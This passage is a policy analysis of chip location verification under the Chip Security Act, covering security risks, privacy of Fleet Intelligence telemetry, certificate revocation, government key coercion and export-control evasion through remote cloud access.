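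The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the location functions in the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The risk depends on how much software the location check adds and how much that software can do. A program that only passes a nonce to the chip and returns a signature gives an attacker little to work with, far less than a program with administrative rights on every server would.

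The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, notes that the bill may not be read as requiring kill switches or *geofencing*, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also says that location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance, which is plausible if the check collects only an identity and a delay. But Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA built for maintenance, also reports how busy each GPU is and how much power it uses. These data could reveal when a company is training a large model. NVIDIA has published the program's source code, so customers can see what it sends but not what NVIDIA does with the data afterwards. A service for export controls should therefore collect less data than Fleet Intelligence does.

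Owners may also worry that the vendor will keep control of chips after selling them. Even without a kill switch, a vendor could make resale difficult by revoking the certificates of second-hand chips, which other companies' services might then reject. To prevent this, regulators could let vendors revoke certificates only when a key or product is no longer secure, and record changes of ownership in the registry instead. Pressure for more control is likely to grow. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. The licence issuer could then block any chip from connecting.

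Foreign buyers also fear that governments could interfere with their chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese officials questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips after discussions in the United States about back doors and kill switches. NVIDIA strongly denies that its products contain them. A government that obtained the vendor's device CA key could certify chips that don't exist, but it would need something else, such as the firmware signing key, to take over a real one. Vendors should keep these keys in separate systems under different people. They could also divide control of the device CA among people in several countries, which would make it harder for any one government to coerce them in secret.

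A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data center in Malaysia without importing any chips, and every chip there would pass its identity and location checks. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued rules against this kind of remote access. They require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). To enforce such rules, inspectors need the cloud companies' customer records or a way to verify workloads. Firmware attestation does not help much, because the same approved firmware can run any customer's program.

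Martin also interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but that he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs.
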